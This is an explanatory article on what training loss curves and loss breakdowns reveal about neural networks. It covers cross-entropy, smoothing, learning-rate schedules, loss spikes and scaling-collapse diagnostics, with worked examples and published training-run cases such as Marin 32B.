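# What training loss curves and loss breakdowns show, and do not show, about what a neural network learned

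## What a loss value measures and how it is recorded

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the first half of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and a computer can only do this if the quality of the outputs is measured by a number, called the loss. A low loss means that the outputs were close to the desired ones on the examples used to calculate it.

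Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a small set of examples, a batch, computes the loss on it, works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the notation that Banburski (2018), in *Class 11*, a set of MIT lecture slides, uses for this update,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i)$$

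$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $B$ for a batch of $b$ examples. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and the learning rate, $\eta$, scales the weight update. A run is one complete training of one network with fixed settings. Repeating a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, gives a slightly different loss.

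People who train networks use the loss in three ways. They plot it over the run and judge from the shape of the curve whether training is going well. They break it down into the terms of a composite loss, or into the contributions of individual examples, to find out where an improvement came from. They also use the final value to rank runs or to guess how well the network will do on other tasks.

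### Cross-entropy, from one token to a corpus

The most common loss for networks that predict text is cross-entropy. These networks, called language models, work in tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Then the next token of the actual text comes in. If the network had given that token the probability $p$, its loss at that position is

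$$\ell = -\ln p$$

The loss at a position is 0 when the network gives the correct token a probability $p$ of 1. It is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1, and 4.61 when $p$ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. How the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens doesn't affect the loss.

The logarithm is there because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so lowering the summed loss is the same thing as raising the probability that the network gives to the text. Dividing by the number of tokens $N$ gives the figure that training programs print, written here as in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026):

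$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Over one batch this is a noisy estimate. Over a whole corpus it is the same average with a far larger $N$.

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Loss is also reported per token, and a network with longer tokens has more to predict at each one, so the values are not directly comparable between networks that split text into tokens differently. To avoid this problem, many comparisons use bits per byte, which is the total loss over a text in bits divided by the text's length in bytes.

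### Reference points for reading a value

A loss of 3.2 means little until one knows what a bad network and a perfect one would score.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens gives each one $1/V$, so its loss is $\ln V$. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Andrej Karpathy padded it to 50,304 in nanoGPT, his small training program, because a multiple of 64 runs faster on the hardware (about 25% faster, according to his note as reproduced in Willison (2023)). Uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}304 \approx 10.83$ over 50,304 tokens and 3.30 over 27 characters. Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends checking before anything else that a freshly initialised classifier with $n$ classes starts at a loss of $-\ln(1/n)$. A first value well above that means that the untrained network puts high probability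 on wrong answers, usually because the initial weights in the last layer are badly scaled.

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked predictions for individual words during training and found that each word's curve began at the chance value, then shifted towards what the word's overall frequency would predict. A network can therefore get its loss well below 10.8 just by learning which tokens are common, before it uses any context.

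Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and it expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 10.83 gives a perplexity of about 50,304, equivalent to choosing at random from an entire vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. One guide to *reproducing gpt2* gives a loss of about 2.85 on held-out web text for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a perplexity of about 17. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a model with 85 million weights (not counting its token embeddings) and a 49,000-token vocabulary finished with a loss of 3.163, a perplexity of about 24. These losses can't be used to rank the models because the texts and vocabularies differ, but they suggest that small language models finish with a loss around 3. A difference of 0.01 in loss changes perplexity by about 1%.

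The good end is harder. It isn't zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after some phrase half of all writers continue with "yes" and half with "no". The best possible network gives each word 0.5 and still pays $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ every time. The general statement is an identity, which *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) sets out for a target distribution $t$ and predictions $P$:

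$$CE(t, P) = H(t) + KL(t \,\|\, P)$$

$H(t)$ is the entropy of the target, or how unpredictable it is, and the KL divergence measures how far the predictions are from the target. Training can only reduce the KL divergence. The entropy is the irreducible floor, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies with the loss of the best possible predictor. The paper also divides this floor into a part that richer context could remove and a part that neither richer context nor a larger network would reduce.

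The lowest achievable loss on natural language, its entropy, is unknown. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that any model's loss on fresh text gives an upper bound on it, and that the bound tightens only with more data and a capable enough model. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that direct estimates of entropy converge extremely slowly as texts get longer. Estimates also depend on the method used. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that a compression program starts with no knowledge of the language and learns it while processing the text, whereas a language model has learned it beforehand, so the model's figure is closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English.

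*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of published models to estimate a loss floor of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. Under the same settings, Kimi-K2-Base, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reaches 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reaches 0.682. If the extrapolation is right, Kimi is within 8% of the floor. However, the paper's sensitivity check gives a range for the floor from 0.593 up to Kimi's 0.638, so the remaining room for improvement could be anywhere from 0.045 bits per byte to almost nothing.

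### Training loss and held-out loss

The floor applies to text that the network has not seen. On text it has seen, a network can memorise which continuation came next and reach a loss near zero. Karpathy's guide uses this to test for bugs by training on a single batch of as few as two examples and checking that the loss falls to the lowest value the task allows, which may be zero. A network that fails this test has something wrong with it. Passing shows that the code works, but not how well the network will predict new data.

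This is why a log normally has two curves. Training loss is the quantity that training lowers, measured on the data the network learns from. Held-out loss, which many papers call "validation loss", is the same measure on data kept out of training. The GPT-2 guide uses about 9.04 billion tokens for training and holds out 4.4 million.

The gap between training loss and held-out loss depends partly on how programs record the two numbers, so it is not a direct measure of memorisation. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) asked why a network's printed training loss differed from its loss on the same data afterwards. An answer quoted the documentation of Keras, a widely used training library, which gives two causes. First, some methods for limiting memorisation operate only during training. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network at each step,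 which makes predictions worse while it is on. A penalty on large weights may also be included in the printed number. Second, the printed value is an average over a full pass through the data, and the network was worse at the start of the pass than at the end. If the loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 2.0 during one pass, the log shows 2.5 for a network whose loss is now 2.0. The program computes held-out loss at the end of the pass with dropout off, so it can be lower than training loss even when nothing is wrong.

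The gap can also mislead in the other direction. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a final training loss of 1.753 and a held-out loss of 2.205 for one of its language models. That gap of 0.45 could come from heavy memorisation, or from a different mix of text in the held-out set, such as more or less code. A test that takes little compute can separate these explanations. It uses the final checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights), with dropout switched off, to compute the plain cross-entropy on three samples: training text the network has seen, unseen text from the same sources, and the usual held-out set. The difference between the first two samples measures memorisation, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the text mix.

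### Smoothing and the horizontal axis

Batches differ in difficulty, so the raw training loss jitters from step to step, and most logging software smooths it before drawing the curve. The usual method is an exponential moving average. With a smoothing weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, each new smoothed value is

$$s_j = \beta s_{j-1} + (1 - \beta) x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the latest raw reading. At $\beta = 0.99$ a new reading counts for 1% and the accumulated past for 99%.

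Smoothing makes the curve lag. When the loss falls steadily, the smoothed line trails the raw one by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ readings, which is 9 readings at $\beta = 0.9$ and 99 at $\beta = 0.99$. If the loss falls by 0.001 per reading, the smoothed curve at 0.99 is about 0.1 too high. Lag can also move a minimum. A learning-rate test raises the learning rate during a short run to see where the loss is lowest. In one example from the fast.ai library's forum, in the thread *Explanation for use of `debias_loss`*, the raw loss was lowest at a learning rate of about 0.2 and the smoothed loss at about 2.0, so using the smoothed minimum to set the learning rate would have made it about ten times too high.

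The start of the smoothed curve also needs a correction. If $s$ begins at zero and the first reading is 10.8, then at $\beta = 0.9$ the first smoothed value is 1.08, which is far too low. Dividing by $1 - \beta^n$ after $n$ readings fixes this. Weights & Biases, a company whose software records training runs, published plotting code that does this. The company's current default smoothing method also accounts for how densely the points lie along the line. Because smoothing methods differ, two programs can draw different curves from the same log.

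Published loss values may also be smoothed. Yu and colleagues report final training loss as an exponential moving average of the last 100 logged values, started at the first of them, with $\beta = 0.99$. That first value keeps a weight of $0.99^{99}$, about 37% of the total, while no other value has more than 1%. If the jitter in successive readings is independent, the result is nearly four times as noisy as a plain mean of the same 100 values. Their difference curves use the corrected form of the average, in which the oldest of 100 values would count for less than 0.6%. Their held-out loss is a single unsmoothed reading. None of this is improper, and the paper documents it fully, but someone who compares a third decimal place between papers is partly comparing recording rules. For held-out loss, Karpathy recommends evaluating on the whole set each time instead of plotting batch losses and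 smoothing them.

How two loss curves compare also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 128 billion tokens in about 32,000 steps and a larger one on 500 billion in about 62,600. The smaller model therefore processed about 4 million tokens per step and the larger about 8 million, so by step 30,000 the larger model had been trained on twice as much text. Plotting loss against tokens corrects for this but ignores the arithmetic per token, which is roughly seven times greater for the larger model because it uses 790 million weights per token and the smaller uses 110 million. Compute can also be measured in more than one way. The larger run used 28 times as much when measured as weights used times tokens processed, but only 7 times as many GPU-hours. One curve can lie below another when plotted against steps and above it when plotted against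 GPU-hours.

### Why many networks share one loss value

Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, "in" and then "Oslo". Network A gives each a probability of 0.4. Network B gives "in" 0.8 and "Oslo" 0.2.

| | Probability of "in" | Probability of "Oslo" | Loss on "in" | Loss on "Oslo" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Network B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.916 |

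The averages are exactly equal, because 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2 are both 0.16. Yet B is much better at the grammar and much worse at the fact. If B puts 0.7 on "Bergen", it gets the city wrong whenever it has to pick one answer. A gets both tokens right, because its remaining 0.6 is spread thinly over many tokens. The loss per token shows this difference between the models. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) builds a test on this idea. It gives a model pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens, then checks whether the correct prompt has the lower perplexity and whether the pivotal tokens account for the difference.

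The same trade between accuracy and confidence exists on whole datasets. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work it out for a yes-or-no task in which the model always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. If it is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its loss is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a) \ln (1-c)$$

A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551. A model with a confidence of 0.9 has the same loss at about 80% accuracy. At 85% accuracy, its loss would be 0.435, and anyone choosing by loss would pick it over the more accurate model.

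To see how often loss and accuracy disagree in a real network, Veličković and colleagues trained one to say whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. The experiment covers one small network on one artificial task, chosen because it is hard for networks of this type. The result on the shorter strings is as important as the result on the longer ones, because it shows that the loss ranked the checkpoints well where the test data resembled the training data.

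Averaging can also hide an error. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the network gave a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.007 to the average, even if that token is the one digit that makes the answer wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of transformers, the standard design of language models. If such a model confidently copies one particular string of bits of each length, then at long enough lengths it miscopies another string that differs from the first by one bit. If it is completely confident on the first string, its loss on the second tends to zero as the strings get longer.

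All of these cases arise because the loss is a single number that depends on every weight in the network. Requiring a network with 124 million weights to have a loss of 2.85 gives one equation in 124 million unknowns, which has an enormous number of solutions. Some of these solutions have different weights but produce the same outputs. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, note that in a network with ReLU units (which pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones), doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next does not change the loss. Other solutions, like A and B, give different answers to the same question.

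## Reading the curve of a single run

A loss curve depends on what the network has learned and on the current size of its weight updates. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how that size changes during a run, can therefore bend the curve even when the network learns at a steady pace.

Most learning-rate schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak over perhaps a few thousand steps. The popular cosine schedule then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave until the run ends. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) keeps the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in the last part, the decay phase.

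With a WSD schedule, the loss falls early, then improves slowly for most of the run, staying above the loss of a comparable cosine run. It drops sharply in the decay phase, often to below where the cosine run ends. The curve does not show that the network stopped learning during the slow stretch, or that it suddenly learned a great deal during the drop.

### Progress that a high learning rate hides

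*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the shape by treating the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it. The landscape is a long valley with steep sides, and a river runs down a gentle slope at the bottom. Training moves the weights downriver, but every batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights also bounce between the hillsides. The loss is the height of the river at that point (the river component) plus the height of the weights above the river (the hill component).

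A short calculation shows how the hill component depends on the learning rate. Take one steep direction, in which the loss rises as $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ with distance $x$ from the river, and let the gradient carry random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks $x$ by a factor $1-\eta h$ and adds a random kick of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The bouncing settles at the variance $v$ where the shrinking and the kicks balance:

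$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}$$

The average extra loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hv$, which is close to $\eta\sigma^2/4$ when $\eta h$ is small, so it grows in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient noise $\sigma^2$. Along the river, where the slope is $g$, each step lowers the loss by about $\eta g^2$. Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles both the speed of progress along the river and the extra loss from noise.

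This explains both parts of the WSD curve. In the stable phase the river component falls steadily, but the hill component keeps the total loss high. When the learning rate drops, the bouncing in the steepest directions dies down within a few steps, and the loss falls to near the level of the river. Much of the improvement that appears in the decay phase therefore happened during the stable phase.

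Wen and colleagues present the valley as a conjecture about language-model training, and their theorems need strong assumptions, such as a one-dimensional river that turns slowly. But they also have direct evidence for the shape. They computed the loss along the straight line in weight space between two checkpoints from the stable phase. The loss fell and then rose, as it would on a line from one hillside to the other. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, it only fell.

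They also propose a reason why text would produce such a landscape. Some tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text, as in a statement of fact, while others are open because many continuations are acceptable. They hypothesize that the predictable tokens make up the river and the open ones the hillsides. They tested this in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model learned the predictable tokens during the stable phase and improved its predictions for the open ones during the decay phase. If the toy model is a good guide, the decay phase improves the network rather than just revealing earlier progress, mostly by making it better at spreading probability over tokens that nobody could predict for certain.

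When a run's loss curve is flat, a researcher can test whether the network is still learning by copying the current checkpoint, training the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to near zero, and measuring the final loss. If copies taken at 40,000 and 60,000 steps end at clearly different losses, the network was learning between those steps, even though the main curve was flat. If they end at the same loss, the network had stalled.

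Wen and colleagues report that a decay phase of about 10% of the training time is enough, and that the exact fraction matters little as long as the decay doesn't begin shortly after a spike in the loss. In their variant of WSD, training continues at the full learning rate from the decayed copy rather than from the checkpoint before the decay. They trained networks of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. A single run of this kind, measured at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, performed about as well as three cosine runs tuned separately for those lengths.

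### A formula for the whole curve

The valley explains the shape of a curve but doesn't predict its values. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give a formula that does. Its starting point is an observation about the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. When the steps are small, a thousand of them move the weights about as far as two thousand steps of half the size, so two runs with the same sum should end at similar losses. In their experiments they did, apart from a gap that depended on how far the learning rate had come down. The law has one part for the sum and another for the gap:

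$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t) + S_W)^{-\alpha} - LD(t)$$

$S_1(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from the end of warmup to step $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum during warmup. $L_0$ is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited training. Without the last term, this is the curve of a run at a constant learning rate. $LD(t)$ is the further reduction that comes from lowering it:

$$LD(t) = B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right), \qquad G(x) = 1-(Cx+1)^{-\beta}$$

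Each cut in the learning rate, $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$, eventually lowers the loss by $B$ times the size of the cut. The factor $G$ spreads this reduction over time, rising from near 0 towards 1 as $S_k(t)$, the sum of the learning rates since the cut, increases. Luo and colleagues first tried a simpler version without $G$, in which the reduction is $B(\eta_0-\eta_t)$, where $\eta_0$ is the peak learning rate. It came close, but it predicts an instant drop after a sudden cut, whereas the real loss falls smoothly.

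The law has seven constants to fit ($L_0$, $A$, $B$, $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$). Three runs or fewer are enough to fit them because every point on a curve counts as data, not just the final loss. After being fitted to curves from a constant, a cosine and a two-stage schedule, the law predicted the curves of WSD runs that were not used in the fit.

In a harder test, Luo and colleagues used the law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, then trained a network of 400 million weights with it on 12 billion tokens. The schedule held the learning rate constant and then lowered it, much like WSD. It beat the cosine schedule and slightly beat two versions of WSD whose settings they had tuned by trial.

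The law covers runs in which every batch is new data and the learning rate never rises again after warmup. It takes the peak learning rate as given. Within those limits, it corrects the common mistake of reading the loss in the middle of a run as the loss a shorter run would have reached. Halfway through a standard cosine schedule, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak. A run planned to end at that step would be down to 10% of the peak, and its loss would be lower.

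### How a run can trail and still win

The simpler version of the law is enough to work an example. The numbers here are invented. Two runs train the same network on the same data for 20,000 steps after warmup. One lowers the learning rate in a straight line from its peak to zero over the whole run. The other holds it at the peak for 16,000 steps and lowers it to zero over the last 4,000. Write the learning rate as a fraction $r$ of the peak, let $S$ be the sum of these fractions in thousands of steps, and suppose that the loss follows

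$$L = 2.5 + 1.5\,S^{-0.5} - 0.2\,(1-r)$$

| Step | Steady decay: $r$ | Steady decay: $S$ | Steady decay: loss | Late decay: $r$ | Late decay: $S$ | Late decay: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.948 | 1 | 10 | 2.974 |
| 16,000 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 2.824 | 1 | 16 | 2.875 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 10 | 2.774 | 0 | 18 | 2.654 |

The run with late decay has a higher loss than the steady run at 10,000 steps, and the gap is wider at 16,000, but it finishes 0.12 lower. Its learning rates had added up to more throughout, reaching 16 by step 16,000 against 9.6 for the steady run. The steady run was ahead then because it had already gained 0.16 of the 0.2 reduction in loss that comes from lowering the learning rate. At step 16,000, the steady run has the better network to use immediately, but the late-decay run is the better one to continue training.

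The size of the reversal comes from the invented constants, but the reversal is a practical problem. In *Scaling with Collapse*, a paper from the chip company Cerebras, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of the Falcon language models chose their final learning rate by continuing whichever run was ahead after warmup. Bergsma and colleagues tested this rule on sets of runs that differed in weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The run that was ahead early on was a good choice for models with 3.3 billion weights, but not for those with 1.7 billion.

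### Spikes

The most obvious sign of trouble in a run is a spike, a sudden jump in the loss. In the valley picture, one or more oversized updates have moved the weights far up a hillside.

After a harmless spike, the loss comes back down within a short stretch of training and rejoins its earlier trend. The later curve should be compared with that trend rather than with the last value before the spike, because a healthy loss would have kept falling in the meantime. A run that was at 2.40 before a spike and is back at 2.40 five thousand steps later has lost five thousand steps of progress. Extending the pre-spike trend over the later curve shows the gap. When recovery takes that long, going back to a checkpoint from before the spike may use less compute than waiting. If the curve settles permanently above the trend, either the network is damaged or the data has changed. Held-out loss can distinguish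 the two because the held-out text stays the same.

Teams still make most of these decisions by eye, as Bergsma and colleagues point out. Large models can train without loss spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports none for the Trinity models, the largest of which has 400 billion weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens. The Trinity recipe combines several measures that could each have helped, including extra normalisation and a newer optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), so the absence of spikes doesn't show which of them mattered.

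Marin 32B is a more instructive case because its developers published the failures. Marin is an open project that trains language models in public, and this one had 32 billion weights. For about 70,000 steps it trained roughly as expected, but with many more loss spikes than the team had seen in its model with 8 billion weights or in a trial with 70 billion. Some outside observers thought the run was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable. The team thought a spike did no harm if the model recovered quickly and stayed on its trajectory, and this view held up for a long time before it failed.

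The log had more to offer than the loss. Large gradients typically came just before a spike, and unusually large weight updates came before the large gradients. So the loss was the last of the three to move. The team used the other two as triggers for a series of fixes:

- Around step 56,400 it lowered the cap on the gradient's overall size from 1.0 to 0.2, which was about the size of a normal gradient in this run. The spikes continued.
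- Around step 72,200 it began to cut back any weight update that was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. This may have made the spikes smaller. The team then switched it off by accident between about 74,000 and 80,000 steps, and thinks that this may have contributed to the greater instability there.
- It also added a rule that skipped such updates altogether.

By step 80,000 the model spiked despite all of these. The team tried to rescue the run from that step's checkpoint without changing the network's design. It rebuilt the optimiser's internal records of past updates, which kept the gradients stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It also tried replacing the optimiser with Muon. The Muon run had a lower loss at first, but only because it was still in warmup. It spiked a little later, and its loss eventually began to climb.

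A change to attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, worked. The network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key, and compares queries with keys by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. When queries and keys grow large, these sums become extreme, and a small change in the weights can switch a token's attention abruptly from one token to another. Normalising the queries and keys (QK-Norm) rescales them to a standard size before the comparison, which keeps the sums within bounds.

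The team loaded the weights from step 80,000 into a network with this change and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, as one would expect after a change to a trained network's attention. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also reports that the loss returned to its expected course within about 10 billion tokens, which is about 300 steps at this batch size. The spikes disappeared, and the next 80,000 steps were stable.

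No run repeated the restart and the new warmup without QK-Norm, so the experiment has no exact control. The two failed rescues come close, since they started from the same checkpoint with a repaired or a new optimiser, and both became unstable again. Large models do not always need QK-Norm. The team's own trial with 70 billion weights had been stable without it, and Marin adds that Meta's Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without it too.

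### When the data changes and the network does not

Later in the same run, near step 190,000 in the decay phase, the training loss jumped to a different level and stayed there, but the held-out losses didn't move. A damaged network would have done worse on the held-out text too, so the team concluded that the training data had changed, although nobody had altered the data mix.

The cause was the shuffling. To avoid storing an enormous list of shuffled positions, Marin's program calculated the position of each item with the formula

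$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the dataset. As long as $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, this visits each item exactly once. But if $a$ is 3, say, the program reads items 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, which is nearly the order in which they lie on disk. If neighbouring items resemble each other, the network gets long stretches of similar text, and its loss goes up or down with how hard that text is.

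The team repeated the decay phase from step 160,000 with a better shuffling method, a Feistel permutation, and the shift did not come back. Held-out losses also improved, though some of that improvement may be due to cleaner mathematical text the team introduced at the same time.

The team switched to cleaner text because of a fault it found through a benchmark instead of the loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with. Some of the test problems had leaked into the training data without certain calculation tags that the standard version of the test contains. This lowered the score, although a leak would be expected to raise it, because the model had learned the problems without the tags and did badly when the tags appeared. In the second attempt, with different training data, the score rose from 54.7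 to 69.1.

### Smaller runs as a reference

A spike in the loss is easy to see, but a slow drift is much harder to spot because a curve that falls a little less than it should still looks healthy. Detecting the drift requires knowing what the curve should have been, which researchers can estimate from smaller networks of the same family.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the loss curves of networks of different sizes fall almost exactly on top of one another after a simple rescaling. They call this collapse. Let $x$ be the fraction of the run completed and $T$ the full length of the run. The normalised loss is

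$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - \hat{L}}{L(T) - \hat{L}}$$

The offset $\hat{L}$ is an estimate of the irreducible loss, or floor. Every normalised curve ends at 1.

Why should the curves agree? Suppose the loss of a network with $p$ weights after $t$ tokens is

$$L = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$$

so that one part of the excess comes from too little training and the other from too small a network. For a given amount of compute, which is roughly proportional to $t$ times $p$, one can look for the length of training that gives the lowest loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$. At the best length, then, the two parts are in the same ratio, $r = \nu/\mu$, for every size of network. Substituting this, with $\hat{L}$ equal to $L_0$, gives

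$$\ell(x) = \frac{r x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

The expression no longer contains the size $p$. If $r$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.5, every network in the family has 21% more reducible loss halfway through its training than at the end.

This derivation applies to a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decays to zero, the curves no longer follow a simple formula, but they agree even better. For much of the decay phase, the differences between sizes were smaller than the noise floor, which is the spread among runs of one network that differ only in their seed. This is possible because Qiu and colleagues divide each curve by its own final loss. A run whose loss is slightly low by chance late in training also ends slightly low, so the division cancels most of the chance variation.

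Their networks were small, with transformers of about 10 to 80 million weights that predicted chess moves or image data. Bergsma and colleagues looked for collapse in ordinary language models of up to 3.9 billion weights. They found it when three things were the same for every size: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per weight, and what they call the timescale of the optimiser,

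$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $D$ is the total number of training tokens and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so the effect of any one update fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. $\tau$ is that number of steps divided by the length of the run. If updates fade over 5,000 steps in a run of 50,000, $\tau$ is 0.1.

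These conditions limit the method. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in both tokens per weight and $\tau$, and their curves don't collapse, but this isn't evidence of a fault in any of them. Qiu and colleagues got the best agreement between curves by subtracting the irreducible loss, but Bergsma and colleagues got it by dividing by the final training loss without subtracting anything.

The final loss is unknown while a run is in progress, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best aligns the run's curve with that of the smallest model between 25% and 50% of the run. In an invented example, a small model's loss is 2.73 at 70% of its run and 2.60 at the end, a ratio of 1.05. A larger model's early curve matches the small one's if its final loss is assumed to be 2.30. Its loss at 70% should therefore be 1.05 × 2.30, or about 2.415. If the loss is 2.45 and still falling, the curve looks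 fine on its own, but the loss is 0.035 higher than it should be.

Cerebras traced a fault in a model with 1.8 billion weights this way, dividing its training loss curve by that of its model with 500 million weights. The two curves had begun to separate at around 60% of the run. On its own, the larger model's loss rose visibly only after 90%, and only with smoothing. A rise that late would suggest a problem with the last part of the data, such as too much repetition. The model was trained on 234 tokens per weight, so the gap between 60% and 90% is roughly 126 billion tokens.

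The earlier date changed the search because the team had restarted the job on a different allocation of hardware at about 60%. The team compared tests at different batch sizes with the reference curve and found a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss. The error occurred only when the hardware processed the batch in pieces of certain sizes. After the team fixed the code and restarted from a point before the separation, the curve followed the reference closely. The account presents the comparison mainly as a way to date the fault, but plotting it during the run could also have revealed the problem much sooner.

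A run can depart from the reference without any fault in the network. In the larger Cerebras models trained on 234 tokens per weight, training loss late in the run was lower than the smaller models had suggested. Held-out loss, which also settled the question about Marin's shuffling, matched the projections, so the extra improvement was confined to the training data.

A failure to collapse can also indicate a poor choice of settings that doesn't show in the final loss. Qiu and colleagues trained networks of increasing width, first with a method that adjusts the learning rate to the width and then with the same learning rate for all. The smaller networks reached virtually identical final losses under both methods, but their normalised curves didn't line up when all widths shared one learning rate. At larger widths, the final loss was also worse with the shared rate.

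The reference curve also solves the problem of the trailing run. Bergsma and colleagues aligned each partial curve with the normalised curve predicted for its settings, then picked the run with the lowest projected final loss rather than the lowest current loss. In their weight-decay tests, 30% of training was enough for this method to choose a setting nearly as good as the best one at 1.7 billion weights, and 10% was enough at 3.3 billion.

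### Faults that are there from the first step

The Cerebras curve went wrong at a particular moment. A fault that is present from the start causes no such sudden change. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in the training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. Hugging Face, the company that trained it, restarted the run after 1 trillion of an eventual 11 trillion tokens because of a bug in tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a network among several processors.

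Each processor fills its share of the layer with random initial weights, and all of them used the same seed, so their shares started out identical. A layer split between two processors this way starts with two copies of the same features. If both copies also receive the same gradients, they stay identical, and the network has less capacity than its number of weights would normally give it.

Such a network can still learn, so its curve need not look broken. One would expect a smooth decline from a smaller healthy network too. Comparing the initial weights on the different processors before the first step catches this bug, because the weights should differ. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't involve the loss. To catch similar faults, one can train a small version of the network twice, once split among processors and once on a single one. If the split version is consistently worse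 by more than the variation between random seeds, something is wrong with the splitting.

For the full-sized run, the nearest equivalent is a forecast of the final loss. In 2026, Marin published one before training a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The model had 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active for any one token. Its compute budget was $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, enough for about a trillion tokens by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. Liang (2026) reported the predicted loss, 2.252, in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The final loss was lower than predicted, according to the note that accompanies the post on Backlist, a digest by Surya Dantuluri, but the exact figure isn't in the note.

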